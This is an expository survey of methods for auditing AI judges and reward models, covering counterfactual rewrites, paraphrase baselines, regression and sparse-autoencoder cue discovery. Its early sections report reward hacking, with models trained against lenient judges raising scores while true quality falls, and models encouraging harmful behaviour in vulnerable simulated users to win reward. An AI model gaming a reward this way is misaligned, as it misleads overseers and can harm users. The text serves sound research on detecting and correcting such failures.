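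In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and science questions. An AI judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric, and rewarded the model for every criterion it credited as met. Every 25 training steps, the researchers had three stronger models check whether the answers really met the criteria that the judge had newly credited.

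With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the share of new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%. The rise may exaggerate how much worse the weak judge became, because once a model stops improving, few of its new credits can be genuine. On a separate medical benchmark, which gives better evidence of real harm, the model trained with the weak judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

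The stronger judge didn't solve the problem, because the rubrics were a poor guide to quality after training. When the three models used the medical rubrics, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged overall quality without the rubrics, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 9% was on criteria that penalised errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each condition only once, and the AI models they used as the reference may make some of the same mistakes as the judge.

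*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids that last weakness by using tasks whose true reward can be calculated exactly. Training on the true reward raised it from 0.731 to 0.871. Training on an overly lenient version raised the lenient score to 0.940 but lowered the true reward to 0.667. Another flawed version did no harm. Leniency mattered only when it applied to something the model could learn to do, so a judge's weight on a cue is most dangerous when a model can easily produce that cue without the quality it normally indicates.

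Captured weights alone therefore can't predict what training will amplify. When Sharma and colleagues used the preference model behind Claude 2 to pick the best of up to 32 responses, two of the forms of sycophancy they measured became less common, but one of those two increased during Claude 2's own reinforcement learning. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models against a judge that predicted how satisfied a user would be. Larger models were less likely than small ones to earn their reward by encouraging harmful behaviour in vulnerable users in simulated therapy conversations, but more likely to do so when users asked a general-purpose chatbot for advice.

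A judge's score can stop tracking quality early in training. In one run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the judge's score and a separate measure of quality rose together for about 240 steps, then quality fell while the score kept rising. An audit at step 200 would have found nothing wrong. A reward model's initial accuracy is also a poor guide to how long it will stay accurate. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared two reward models that performed about equally well at first, and the smaller one lost accuracy much faster during training.

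Updating the reward model helps only temporarily. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a reward model trained on an expert model's scores. Each update restored its agreement with the expert, but the model being trained against this reward model over-optimised again within 200 steps.

A developer who relies on an audit should therefore repeat it during training, with responses from the latest version of the model. New scores from the judge are easy to get, but measuring the criterion requires new labels. A developer who reuses the old validities instead could find that the judge's weights haven't changed and wrongly conclude that the judge is still accurate.

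## Changing one cue at a time

If a regression on existing responses leaves out correctness, it can attribute the effect of correctness to length, as in the worked example. A researcher can rarely be sure that nothing is missing, but can instead lengthen an answer, change nothing else and see whether the verdict changes. Two versions of an item meant to differ in only one cue are called a *counterfactual pair*.

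Suppose the researcher in that example lengthens every answer by one standard deviation without changing its correctness. The noisy judge ignores length, so its average score wouldn't change. The judge that likes length would raise its scores by 0.60, its true weight on length. The researcher can find both effects without measuring correctness or even thinking of it. For the second judge, a regression on length alone gives 0.76. A regression weight equals the causal effect only if the regression includes every relevant cue that varies with length, measures them all accurately and combines them as the judge does.

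The two estimates can also differ because they hold different things constant. If a rewriter deletes the hedging from an answer, the answer also gets shorter, so the change in score includes the effect of length. A regression that includes length as a cue estimates the effect of hedging among answers of equal length.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared the two methods on the same question. Two versions of Google's Gemma model gave different scores to proposals for machine-learning research, and a proposal's length and style correlated most strongly with the gap. But compressing 24 of the proposals changed the gap by 0.02 standard deviations, and rewriting them in a neutral style changed it by 0.04. Neither change was distinguishable from zero. Length and style may therefore have predicted the gap only because they are correlated with something else, though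 24 proposals are too few to rule out a modest effect.

### Rewriting twice

Changing only one thing about a text is difficult. A language model that rewrites a positive film review as a negative one may also correct the spelling, and a reward model may respond to that. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting each response twice:

1. Take a response that has the attribute, such as a positive review. Ask a language model to make it negative and change nothing else.
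2. Ask the language model to make the new version positive again.
3. Score the two rewritten versions, ignoring the original, and subtract the negative one's score from the positive one's.
4. Do the same for responses that start without the attribute, in the opposite order, and average all the differences.

Both versions in step 3 have been through the rewriter. If it always corrects spelling, both are spelled correctly, and the correction cancels out of the difference.

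To test this, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that a reward model should ignore, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos to the reviews that did. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, fixing the typos along the way, and the score rose to −5.6. With this single rewrite, the estimated effect of starting with a vowel is −2. GPT-4o then rewrote the review to start with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of zero. As the researchers added more typos, the estimates from a single rewrite and from a plain comparison of the original reviews became more and more negative, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero.

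The average change in score over responses that started with the attribute is the effect of removing it, and the average over the others is the effect of adding it. These effects can differ substantially. For example, making a helpful answer unhelpful may lower its score more than making an unhelpful answer helpful raises it, and a single regression weight would hide the difference.

On several leading reward models, plain comparisons gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of plain comparisons. Whether they are right depends on what "longer" means. A rewriter that must lengthen an answer and change nothing else can only pad it, whereas naturally longer answers often contain more. A reward model could give almost no extra reward for padding and still score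 long answers higher for their content, which would hardly count as a bias.

### When the rewriter's changes don't cancel

RATE gives the right average effect under two assumptions. One is that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. This fails when changing the attribute also changes something else that affects the score. In one of Reber and colleagues' published samples, the rewriter made a response more negative by turning a list of what a criminal-justice degree can do into a list of what it can't. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when the rewriter made the response positive again. RATE counts the whole difference as an effect of sentiment, but the negative version may have scored lower because it was false or beside the point.

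Rewriters may also be better at adding an attribute than removing one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated the quality of ordinary rewrites at 9.38 out of 10 for adding an attribute but 7.97 for removing one. With a more guided method, the ratings were closer, at 9.60 and 9.32.

RATE also assumes that the side effects add to the score independently of the attribute. Suppose a reward model gives two extra points for length in tidy answers and none in untidy ones, and half of the original answers are untidy. The true average effect of length is one point, but RATE would estimate two because the rewriter tidies every answer.

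Some attributes don't suit every text. When GPT-4o had to add sentiment to a neutral question about folding clothes, it produced a question about whether they should be "frustratingly square". A judge may react to the odd wording more than to the sentiment. The older dispute over artificial vignettes applies here too, since a judge may treat strange cases differently from ordinary ones. Reber and colleagues check their rewrites by reading them and acknowledge that this is subjective.

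### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

Even a perfect edit changes some words, and language models sometimes change their answers when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. It changed almost as many, 14.1%, when the researchers paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, so the first figure is not good evidence of gender bias on its own.

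They therefore compare each edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the words. This matters because bigger paraphrases change more answers. On one question, about whether patients could look after themselves at home, a small Llama model changed 6% of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5% of the text and 14% when a paraphrase altered 60%.

Yang, Levy and colleagues used this baseline to repeat an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. Only 5 of their 120 tests were significant, all for colourful language with the smaller of two models. This is weaker evidence of no effect than it may seem, because the study had only 100 patients and paraphrasing a medical case can change its meaning slightly, which makes the baseline too demanding.

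Counting changed answers also ignores their direction. A paraphrase and a gender swap might change the same number of answers, but the paraphrase only adds noise if its changes go equally in both directions, while the swap shows a bias if its changes go mostly one way. The researchers tested for this with short biographies of professors and nurses. Changing a man's biography to a woman's lowered the log odds that Qwen3-32B would label the person a professor by about 0.5. This effect was highly significant, but the share of labels that changed was only 0.7 percentage points higher for the swap than for a paraphrase, because most biographies made the profession obvious. Such a bias would matter more for people whose biographies are ambiguous.

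Additions to a prompt need a control as well. Zhang and Yang tried to narrow the gap between two versions of the Qwen model by giving both the same list of facts about each proposal. The gap shrank from 0.32 standard deviations to 0.24. When they instead gave both versions general facts about the research area, which revealed nothing about the proposal, it shrank to 0.15. Without this comparison, they might have concluded that the versions disagreed partly because they had different information.

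### Reward models and people on the same pairs

An experiment on a judge measures only utilisation. To measure validity experimentally, a researcher has to test how the same edit affects the criterion. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this by showing the same pairs of answers to models and people. They studied length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, then used double rewriting to produce one version with more of the feature and one with less.

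Four reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection of preference data, scored both versions. Three AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose between them. Three people rated each pair, and the majority decided the human preference. For vagueness, the questions were about language-processing research and the researchers rated the pairs themselves. Crowdworkers rated all the other pairs.

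The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. They chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. The AI judges chose the more sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

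Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each feature with the choices. The average correlation was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. In the lens model's terms, the first is the features' utilisation and the second is their validity, with human preference as the criterion. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as "nearly three times more predictive" of the models' preferences, but that compares only the sizes of the correlations. The difference in sign is more serious, because it means that, on average, the reward models favoured the features and people slightly disliked them. The exception was structure, which both favoured.

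The human ratings are a poor criterion for some of the features. Bharadwaj and colleagues score agreement as 1 for a unanimous vote and 2/3 for a two-to-one vote, so three people choosing between the versions at random would average 75%. Agreement was 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy, so many of those majorities may be close to chance, and no model could match them reliably. Agreement was highest on vagueness, at 85.7%, but those raters knew what the study was about.

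In the example vagueness pair that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the vague version is a series of headed points and the specific one is continuous prose. The reward models strongly favoured structure, so some of their apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for lists. Double rewriting doesn't separate the two effects if the rewriter adds headings whenever it makes an answer vaguer.

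The study also shows how found and edited responses can give different results. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the training data, when only one response contained jargon, that response was preferred 54.4% of the time. But when the researchers deliberately varied the jargon, people usually rejected the version that had it. Jargon may have been more common in better answers in the training data, in which case the reward models learned to reward a feature that only accompanied quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest instead that people notice jargon more when little else differs. The raters and questions also differed, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

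### Retraining on edited pairs

The researchers then tried to correct the reward models. They took pairs from the training data in which neither response had the feature, added the feature to the rejected response, and trained the models to keep preferring the chosen one. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the models' scores on a general benchmark hardly changed. The table gives the results by feature.

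| Feature | Agreement among raters | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 85.7% | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | 77.3% | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | 71.9% | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | 74.1% | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | 80.7% | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from zero. The intervals are probably too wide, because they treat the verdicts before and after retraining as separate samples, although both sets concern the same pairs. The slight deterioration for structure makes sense, because the reward models already favored structure about as much as people did, and every new training example labeled the structured response as the worse one. A developer should therefore check that a model overuses a cue before training it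 against that cue.

### Recognising a cue and using it

A judge can use a cue without mentioning it, as in the date-label experiments, or recognise a relevant cue and then ignore it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 language models on 500 invented scenarios with conflicting evidence. In one type of scenario, two sources disagree. One source was right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked the models which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which of the two reports to accept. They then swapped the records and asked again.

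The next table gives results from the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The effect is the change, in percentage points, in how often the model sided with a source when that source got the better record.

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
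| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |

All six models identified the more reliable source, but reliability never changed Qwen3.8-27B's choice. This is strong evidence that asking a judge about a cue can't show whether the cue affects its verdicts. The effects don't measure how much weight a model gives to reliability, because the scenarios balance the two sides in other respects, so even a slight preference for reliable sources could decide every choice. GPT-6 Sol's 100-point effect shows that a source's record decides its choice when the sides are otherwise even, but not how much contrary evidence would outweigh that record.

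The size of an effect also depended on the other cues. Zhang and colleagues varied whether two reports came from independent observations or from the same one, which should matter because a second report of the same observation adds no evidence. Independence changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points in scenarios that also varied the sources' records, but by 42.3 points in another set. The records had an effect of 94.3 points in the first set, so they probably determined nearly every choice and left little room for independence to matter. A researcher who tested independence only in the first set would have concluded that GPT-6 Sol ignores it.

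The effect also depended on the wording of the prompt. At first, the sources' records had an effect of only 1.0 point on Qwen3.5-27B across all 500 scenarios. When the researchers restated the relevant facts at the end of the prompt, the effect rose to 25.6 points, and when they organised the facts by source and added a rule for weighing evidence, it rose to 64.4. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect never exceeded 0.6 points with any prompt. An audit of an AI judge should therefore use the exact prompt the judge will have in practice.

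### A statistical test for realistic changes

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses ten kinds of change to test whether a reward model still picks the better response when the text is messier than its test questions. Five change the user's prompt, for example by adding typos, odd spacing or an irrelevant web link. The other five change the responses by making them longer, adding formatting, swapping words for synonyms, or putting them in another language with or without added formatting.

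For each pair of responses, the test calculates the reward model's confidence in the better one,

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of better response − score of worse response))

before and after the change. The effect size is the average fall in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the falls. To find out whether chance could explain it, the test randomly reverses the sign of each pair's fall many times. If the change made no systematic difference, rises and falls would be equally likely, so the real average should look like the shuffled ones. The test also adjusts for the number of comparisons, since some of them would look significant by chance.

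Zang and colleagues applied it to 26 reward models and concluded that 21 of them fail on general chat questions. Synonyms and translation did the most damage. Translation lowered confidence most in OffsetBias, by 0.74 standard deviations. Its developers had designed it to resist several known biases, including length, and longer responses didn't lower its confidence at all. So correcting a reward model for some cues doesn't necessarily make it robust to others.

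Zang and colleagues infer that reward models rely more on matching words than on meaning. But they also write that synonyms and translation "alter the semantic core of the response". If the meaning has changed, a change in confidence may be justified.

This test measures something different from RATE. It changes both responses in a pair, so if a reward model gave every longer answer the same bonus, the bonus would cancel out and the model would pass the length test. A failure shows that a change interferes with the model's ability to tell good responses from bad ones, but not that the model rewards the change. The test also needs continuous scores, so it doesn't suit AI judges that only name a winner.

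To see whether failures matter in training, Zang and colleagues chose five reward models with low risk and five with high risk. They used each to train one language model on clean data and another on data with the changes, and had GPT-5 compare the two. The riskier the reward model, the worse the language model trained on changed data did against the one trained on clean data, with a rank correlation of −0.88. This is moderate evidence, because choosing reward models from the two extremes inflates the correlation, and the training used the same set of chat prompts as the audit.

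### Effects that may be justified

A causal effect shows that a judge responds to a cue, but the response may be correct. A patient's sex should affect some diagnoses, and technical terms may serve an expert better. Yang, Levy and colleagues say that their method measures sensitivity and doesn't determine whether it is appropriate. They had reason to think gender shouldn't matter in the cases they chose.

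An average effect can combine justified and unjustified responses, just as a single regression weight for agreeing with the user can. Suppose the user is right half the time. One judge adds a point whenever an answer agrees with the user, and another adds two points for agreement when the user is right and none when the user is wrong. Both have an average effect of one point, but only the first rewards flattery. To distinguish them, a researcher has to estimate the effect separately for when the user is right and when the user is wrong.

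## When there are many cues or nobody has named them

A researcher can edit a cue, or estimate its weight by regression, only after thinking of it. For a judge that reads whole texts, the list of cues could run to hundreds and still omit the one that matters most. Collecting more verdicts helps when there are too many cues for the number of cases, or when the cues are too correlated to separate, but it doesn't help if an important cue is missing from the list.

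### How precise are the weights?

The standard error of a standardised weight is approximately

√[(1 − R²) / ((n − k − 1)(1 − R_j²))]

where n is the number of cases and k the number of cues. R² is the share of the variance in the verdicts that all the cues explain, and R_j² is the share of the variance in cue j that the other cues explain. Both are the values a researcher would find in a very large set of cases. The table assumes an R² of 0.7.

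| Cases | Cues | R_j² | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 87 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 87 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 50,000 | 87 | 0.9 | 0.008 |

Having 87 cues instead of five nearly triples the standard error, and so does the stronger correlation. With both, the 95% confidence interval extends almost 1 above and below the estimate, which is too wide to be useful for a standardised weight. The regression would still appear to fit very well, because overfitting would raise the share of variance it explains in those 100 verdicts to about 96%.

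An AI can easily judge the 50,000 cases in the last row, about as many as in the 87-attribute study by Cao and colleagues. Even 840 cases would bring the standard error back down to 0.06. Adding cases helps less when cues are near-duplicates. If the other cues explain 99.9% of a cue's variance, as they might for the number of words when the list also includes the number of characters, the standard error is 0.08 even with 50,000 cases. It's usually better to merge such cues.

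Omitting a cue biases the estimated weights, and adding cases doesn't reduce that bias. In the worked example, omitting correctness raised the weight on length from 0.60 to 0.76 for the judge that rewards length. With 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.63 to 0.89. With 50,000, it runs from 0.754 to 0.766, which is narrower but still centered on the wrong weight. A positive C can indicate that a cue is missing but doesn't identify which one.

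### What shrinking does to the weights

When cues overlap, ordinary least squares can give one cue a large positive weight and its near-duplicate a large negative one. Researchers often prevent this by minimising the squared error plus a penalty for large weights. *Ridge regression* penalises the sum of the squared weights. The *lasso*, a form of sparse regression, penalises the sum of their absolute values and sets some weights to exactly zero. Both can improve predictions when cases are scarce, but they change what the weights mean.

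The next table applies them to the two judges from the worked example, whose cues correlate at 0.4. The penalty adds 0.5 times the relevant sum to the mean squared error. The table assumes unlimited cases, so none of the differences are due to chance.

| | Likes length: correctness | Likes length: length | Ignores length: correctness | Ignores length: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0 |
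| Ridge | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Lasso | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0 |

Ridge regression gives length a positive weight even for the judge that ignores it. As the penalty grows, the ridge weights become proportional to the simple correlations between the cues and the verdicts. A ridge weight is therefore a compromise between a cue's effect with the other cues held constant and its overall association with the verdicts. The penalty sets the balance between the two, and researchers usually choose it to predict new cases well, not to make the weights easy to interpret.

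The lasso correctly gives length a weight of zero for that judge. For the other judge, it makes length look almost twice as important as correctness, when the true ratio is 1.5. With a penalty above 1.12, the lasso would drop correctness, although this judge uses it. A lasso weight of zero is therefore weak evidence that a judge ignores a cue, because it means only that the cue didn't improve the fit enough to justify the penalty. When two cues are nearly identical, the lasso may keep one rather than the other by chance.

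A safer approach is to run the lasso on half of the cases to choose cues, then fit an ordinary regression with those cues to the other half. Testing the cues on the same cases used to choose them would make them look more significant than they are.

### Errors in the coded cues

Even a complete list of cues gives biased weights if a language model codes them badly. In the earlier example, random errors in coding correctness gave length a weight of 0.09 for a judge that ignores length. For the judge that likes length, the same errors would lower the weight on correctness from 0.40 to 0.32 and raise the weight on length from 0.60 to 0.65. Since length is much easier to code than correctness, an audit will tend to exaggerate how much a judge relies on length when longer answers are generally more correct.

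Systematic errors can have the opposite effect. Suppose the coder overrates longer answers, so that its rating of correctness equals true correctness plus 0.3 times length. Among answers with the same rating, the longer ones are then less correct. A judge that rewards only true correctness would appear to penalise length, with a weight of −0.19.

The right coding also depends on the question. A judge may mistake long answers for correct ones and reward only the answers it believes are correct. Length will then get a positive weight if the researcher codes true correctness, but it may get no weight if the researcher uses the judge's own ratings of correctness. Both results are accurate, but only the first shows that length affects the verdicts.

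More cases won't remove these biases either. But a researcher can hand-code a random sample, estimate the errors and correct the weights for them.

### Letting an algorithm propose the cues

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes HypotheSAEs, a method for finding cues nobody has listed. It starts with an embedding of each text, a list of 1,536 numbers that are hard to interpret individually. It then trains a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network, to reconstruct each embedding as closely as possible from a few features in a larger set. Since any one text expresses only a small fraction of all concepts, the features often correspond to concepts that people recognise.

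The researchers then run a lasso regression of the outcome on the features, adjusting the penalty until the desired number of features remains. For each remaining feature, GPT-4o reads ten texts in which the feature is strongly active and ten in which it is weakly active, and proposes a description of the difference. It repeats this several times, and the researchers keep the description that best separates further examples.

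To test the description without the autoencoder, GPT-4o-mini then codes new texts using only the words of the description, and a regression shows whether these codes predict the outcome. In three data sets, 45 of 60 descriptions passed, compared with at most 24 for each of three rival methods. One data set came from experiments in which a website randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article. Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, and those that asked the reader a question got fewer.

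*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to preference labels. An autoencoder describes the difference between two responses' embeddings with 32 features, about four of which are active for each pair. The researchers then estimate how each feature relates to people's choices, controlling for the difference in length. The same method would work on an AI judge's choices.

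Across seven data sets, the features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.) The features captured about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. In 60% of pairs, at least one active feature also matched the reason the person had written for their choice, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

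One discovery was that refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points on LMArena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Many of the refused requests were for harmful content. The researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other scores hardly changed. This is good evidence that the original labels on those pairs had made the reward model disfavour refusals, and that the method had found a cue worth knowing about.

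The method can only find cues that the embeddings represent. Movva, Milli and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. An auditor who used the method on an AI judge of mathematical answers might therefore find many stylistic cues but miss correctness, the most important one.

### When a description misleads

A description can be too narrow or too broad. Movva, Peng and colleagues tested HypotheSAEs on Wikipedia articles whose categories they already knew. The method found two of five categories exactly, but it described a category of roads in the north-eastern United States as New York State routes, and a category of battles since 1800 as historical battles in general.

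They also prove a limit on how much such errors matter. Suppose the outcome lies between 0 and 1, and measure a feature's predictiveness by the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without it. *Precision* and *recall* measure how often the feature and the described concept occur together. The description's predictiveness can differ from the feature's by at most

(1 − the smaller of precision and recall) / (the smaller of the shares of texts without the feature and without the concept)

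If the feature and the concept each occur in 10% of texts and both precision and recall are 90%, the limit is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. If the feature changes the win rate by 0.30, its description then changes it by at least 0.19. If precision and recall are only 70%, the limit is 0.33, and the description might predict nothing. The result covers one feature at a time, so it doesn't limit the error in a regression weight when several cues are correlated.

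In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, a description passes if codes based on it correlate significantly with the feature in 300 new pairs. This test is easy to pass. With an adjustment for 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 would be enough, although the description would explain only about 3% of the feature's variation. A researcher should look at the size of the correlation as well as its significance.

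Even an accurate description can suggest the wrong explanation. In a data set called Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. The raters were probably penalising irrelevance, because when the researchers read the responses, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the user's question. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. But a reward model trained on these choices might learn to penalise sustainability even where it is relevant.

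Averaging across cases can also hide a cue whose effect reverses from one kind of case to another. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts HypotheSAEs to account for such differences when selecting features. For an AI judge, this could mean looking for cues separately in medical and legal questions.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites work by Paulo and Belrose showing that autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features. An auditor should therefore train several and be suspicious of a cue that appears in only one.

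Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovering concepts and less useful for acting on known ones. Once researchers have a description of a concept, they can code it directly or test it with counterfactual pairs.

### Faces and detention decisions

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, looked for unnamed cues in judges' decisions about whether people who have been arrested must wait for trial in jail. They used 51,751 arrests from 2017 to 2020 in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, and trained a neural network to predict the decision from the defendant's police photograph alone.

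The network's AUC was 0.625. A model that also used the charge, criminal record, age and gender reached 0.780, so the photograph alone gave 45% of the full model's improvement over guessing. By R², the share was 27%. Judges detained defendants in the top quarter of the network's predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter, compared with a difference of 4.8 points between violent and non-violent charges. Demographic features, ratings of qualities such as trustworthiness, and people's guesses about the judges' decisions together explained just 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions.

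To find out what else the network was using, the researchers generated pairs of artificial faces that were as similar as possible except that the network predicted a higher risk of detention for one. The researchers might have read their own ideas into the pairs, so they paid outsiders to guess which face had the higher predicted risk and told them whether they were right. The outsiders' accuracy rose to nearly 70%, and many of them described the same difference, which the researchers called "well-groomed". A separate group then rated real photographs for grooming, and these ratings correlated with the network's predictions.

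The researchers repeated the procedure with grooming held constant and found a second cue, "heavy-faced". Judges detained the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter. They detained the heaviest-faced quarter 7 points less often than the least heavy-faced quarter. People who worked in a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not recognised either cue.

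Ludwig and Mullainathan also set aside 19,009 cases and didn't examine them until a journal had accepted the paper. The main results held in those cases, which is strong evidence that the cues predict these judges' decisions. The evidence that the cues cause the decisions is weaker. In a laboratory experiment, people playing a judge were more likely to detain a defendant when the researchers had altered the photograph to make the defendant look less groomed or less heavy-faced. But real judges also hear from police, lawyers and sometimes relatives, and the data don't include what those people say.

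The researchers then compared the judges' use of the face with its validity. By law, judges are supposed to decide according to risk. A one-unit rise in a defendant's predicted risk of rearrest raised detention by 0.61, and a one-unit rise in the network's prediction from the face raised it by 0.70. If judges used the face only as a sign of risk, a one-unit rise in the face prediction should raise rearrest by 0.70/0.61, or about 1.14. Among released defendants, it raised rearrest by only 0.61.

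Nobody knows whether the detained defendants would have been rearrested. The relation among them would have to be 2.88 to make up the difference. Ludwig and Mullainathan consider that implausible, so they tentatively conclude that the judges were making a mistake. Rearrest is an imperfect criterion, though, because it depends on whom the police choose to arrest, and because judges may also worry about defendants who don't return to court.

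### Named criteria against the full text

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a list of cues still misses after a researcher has named as many as possible. They used 42 tasks from seven fields, covering 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements. The tasks include predicting which papers a conference accepts, which changes a software project adopts and which jokes get the most votes.

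The researchers used four automatic methods, including HypotheSAEs, to find criteria that predict each outcome. Some criteria were programs, such as a check that no software test stops working. Others were descriptions that a language model applied, such as "no stumbles read aloud". The researchers trained one model to predict the outcome from the scores on these criteria and another to predict it from the full text, usually together with the scores. The gap between them is

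(AUC from full text − AUC from criteria) / (AUC from full text − 0.5)

For votes on Reddit stories, the two AUCs were 0.792 and 0.665, so the named criteria missed 43% of the predictable signal. The next table shows the gaps by field.

| Field | Gap for the field | Gaps for particular tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | 34% to 39% | Prizes 36%, acceptance 39%, citations 42% |
| Creative writing | 34% to 39% | Best-of lists 0%, votes on stories 43% |
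| Software | At most 15% | 8% to 28% |
| Mathematics | At most 15% | 8% to 26% |
| Journalism and law | At most 15% | |
| Humour | | Votes on Reddit jokes about 15% |

Descriptions such as "misdirection/reveal" captured most of the signal in humour, which the researchers had expected to be one of the hardest fields to put into words. Programs captured only 34% of what all the named criteria could predict about humour, their lowest share in any field.

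Spangher and colleagues also report that the full-text model agreed better with people's choices. When the two models picked different papers as the most cited, the full-text model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria model. A developer who trains a model only on named criteria may therefore neglect much of what readers value.

### Tacit standard, spurious cue or failed search?

The gap might exist because people share a standard they can't put into words. But the full-text model might be using a spurious cue, such as a sign of a story's posting date, or the search might have missed criteria that someone could name.

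To estimate what the search missed, the researchers adapted a method that ecologists use to count unseen species. If most of the animals in the latest trap are species already on the list, few species probably remain. Similarly, if a share μ of the criteria in the latest round of the search were new, and that round raised the AUC by G, the criteria still missing should add at most about

G·μ / (1 − μ)

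For example, if the last round added 0.004 and a quarter of its proposals were new, all later rounds together would add at most about 0.0013. On the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the estimated limit was 0.668. More searching of the same kind would therefore hardly narrow the gap.

This calculation assumes that the search finds the most valuable criteria first. The researchers tested it by stopping seven searches early, at a total of 30 points, and the later gains never exceeded the estimate. But the estimate can't account for criteria that the search would never find. All the criteria came from automatic methods or from an existing collection of written rubrics and guidelines, and no expert wrote any for the study. The result is therefore good evidence that these methods had little left to find, but much weaker evidence that an experienced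 editor would have nothing to add.

Some criteria may also be easy to name but hard to measure. Two people read stories that the full-text model rated much more highly than the criteria model did, and noticed clear writing, twists and novelty. Novelty depends on what others have written. The full-text model has trained on thousands of stories from the collection, but a language model that scores one story at a time can't compare it with the rest. The researchers tried to name what the criteria missed, and no attempt closed more than 0.025 of the gap in AUC. That could be because nobody can express the standard, but it could just as easily be because the criteria were measured poorly.

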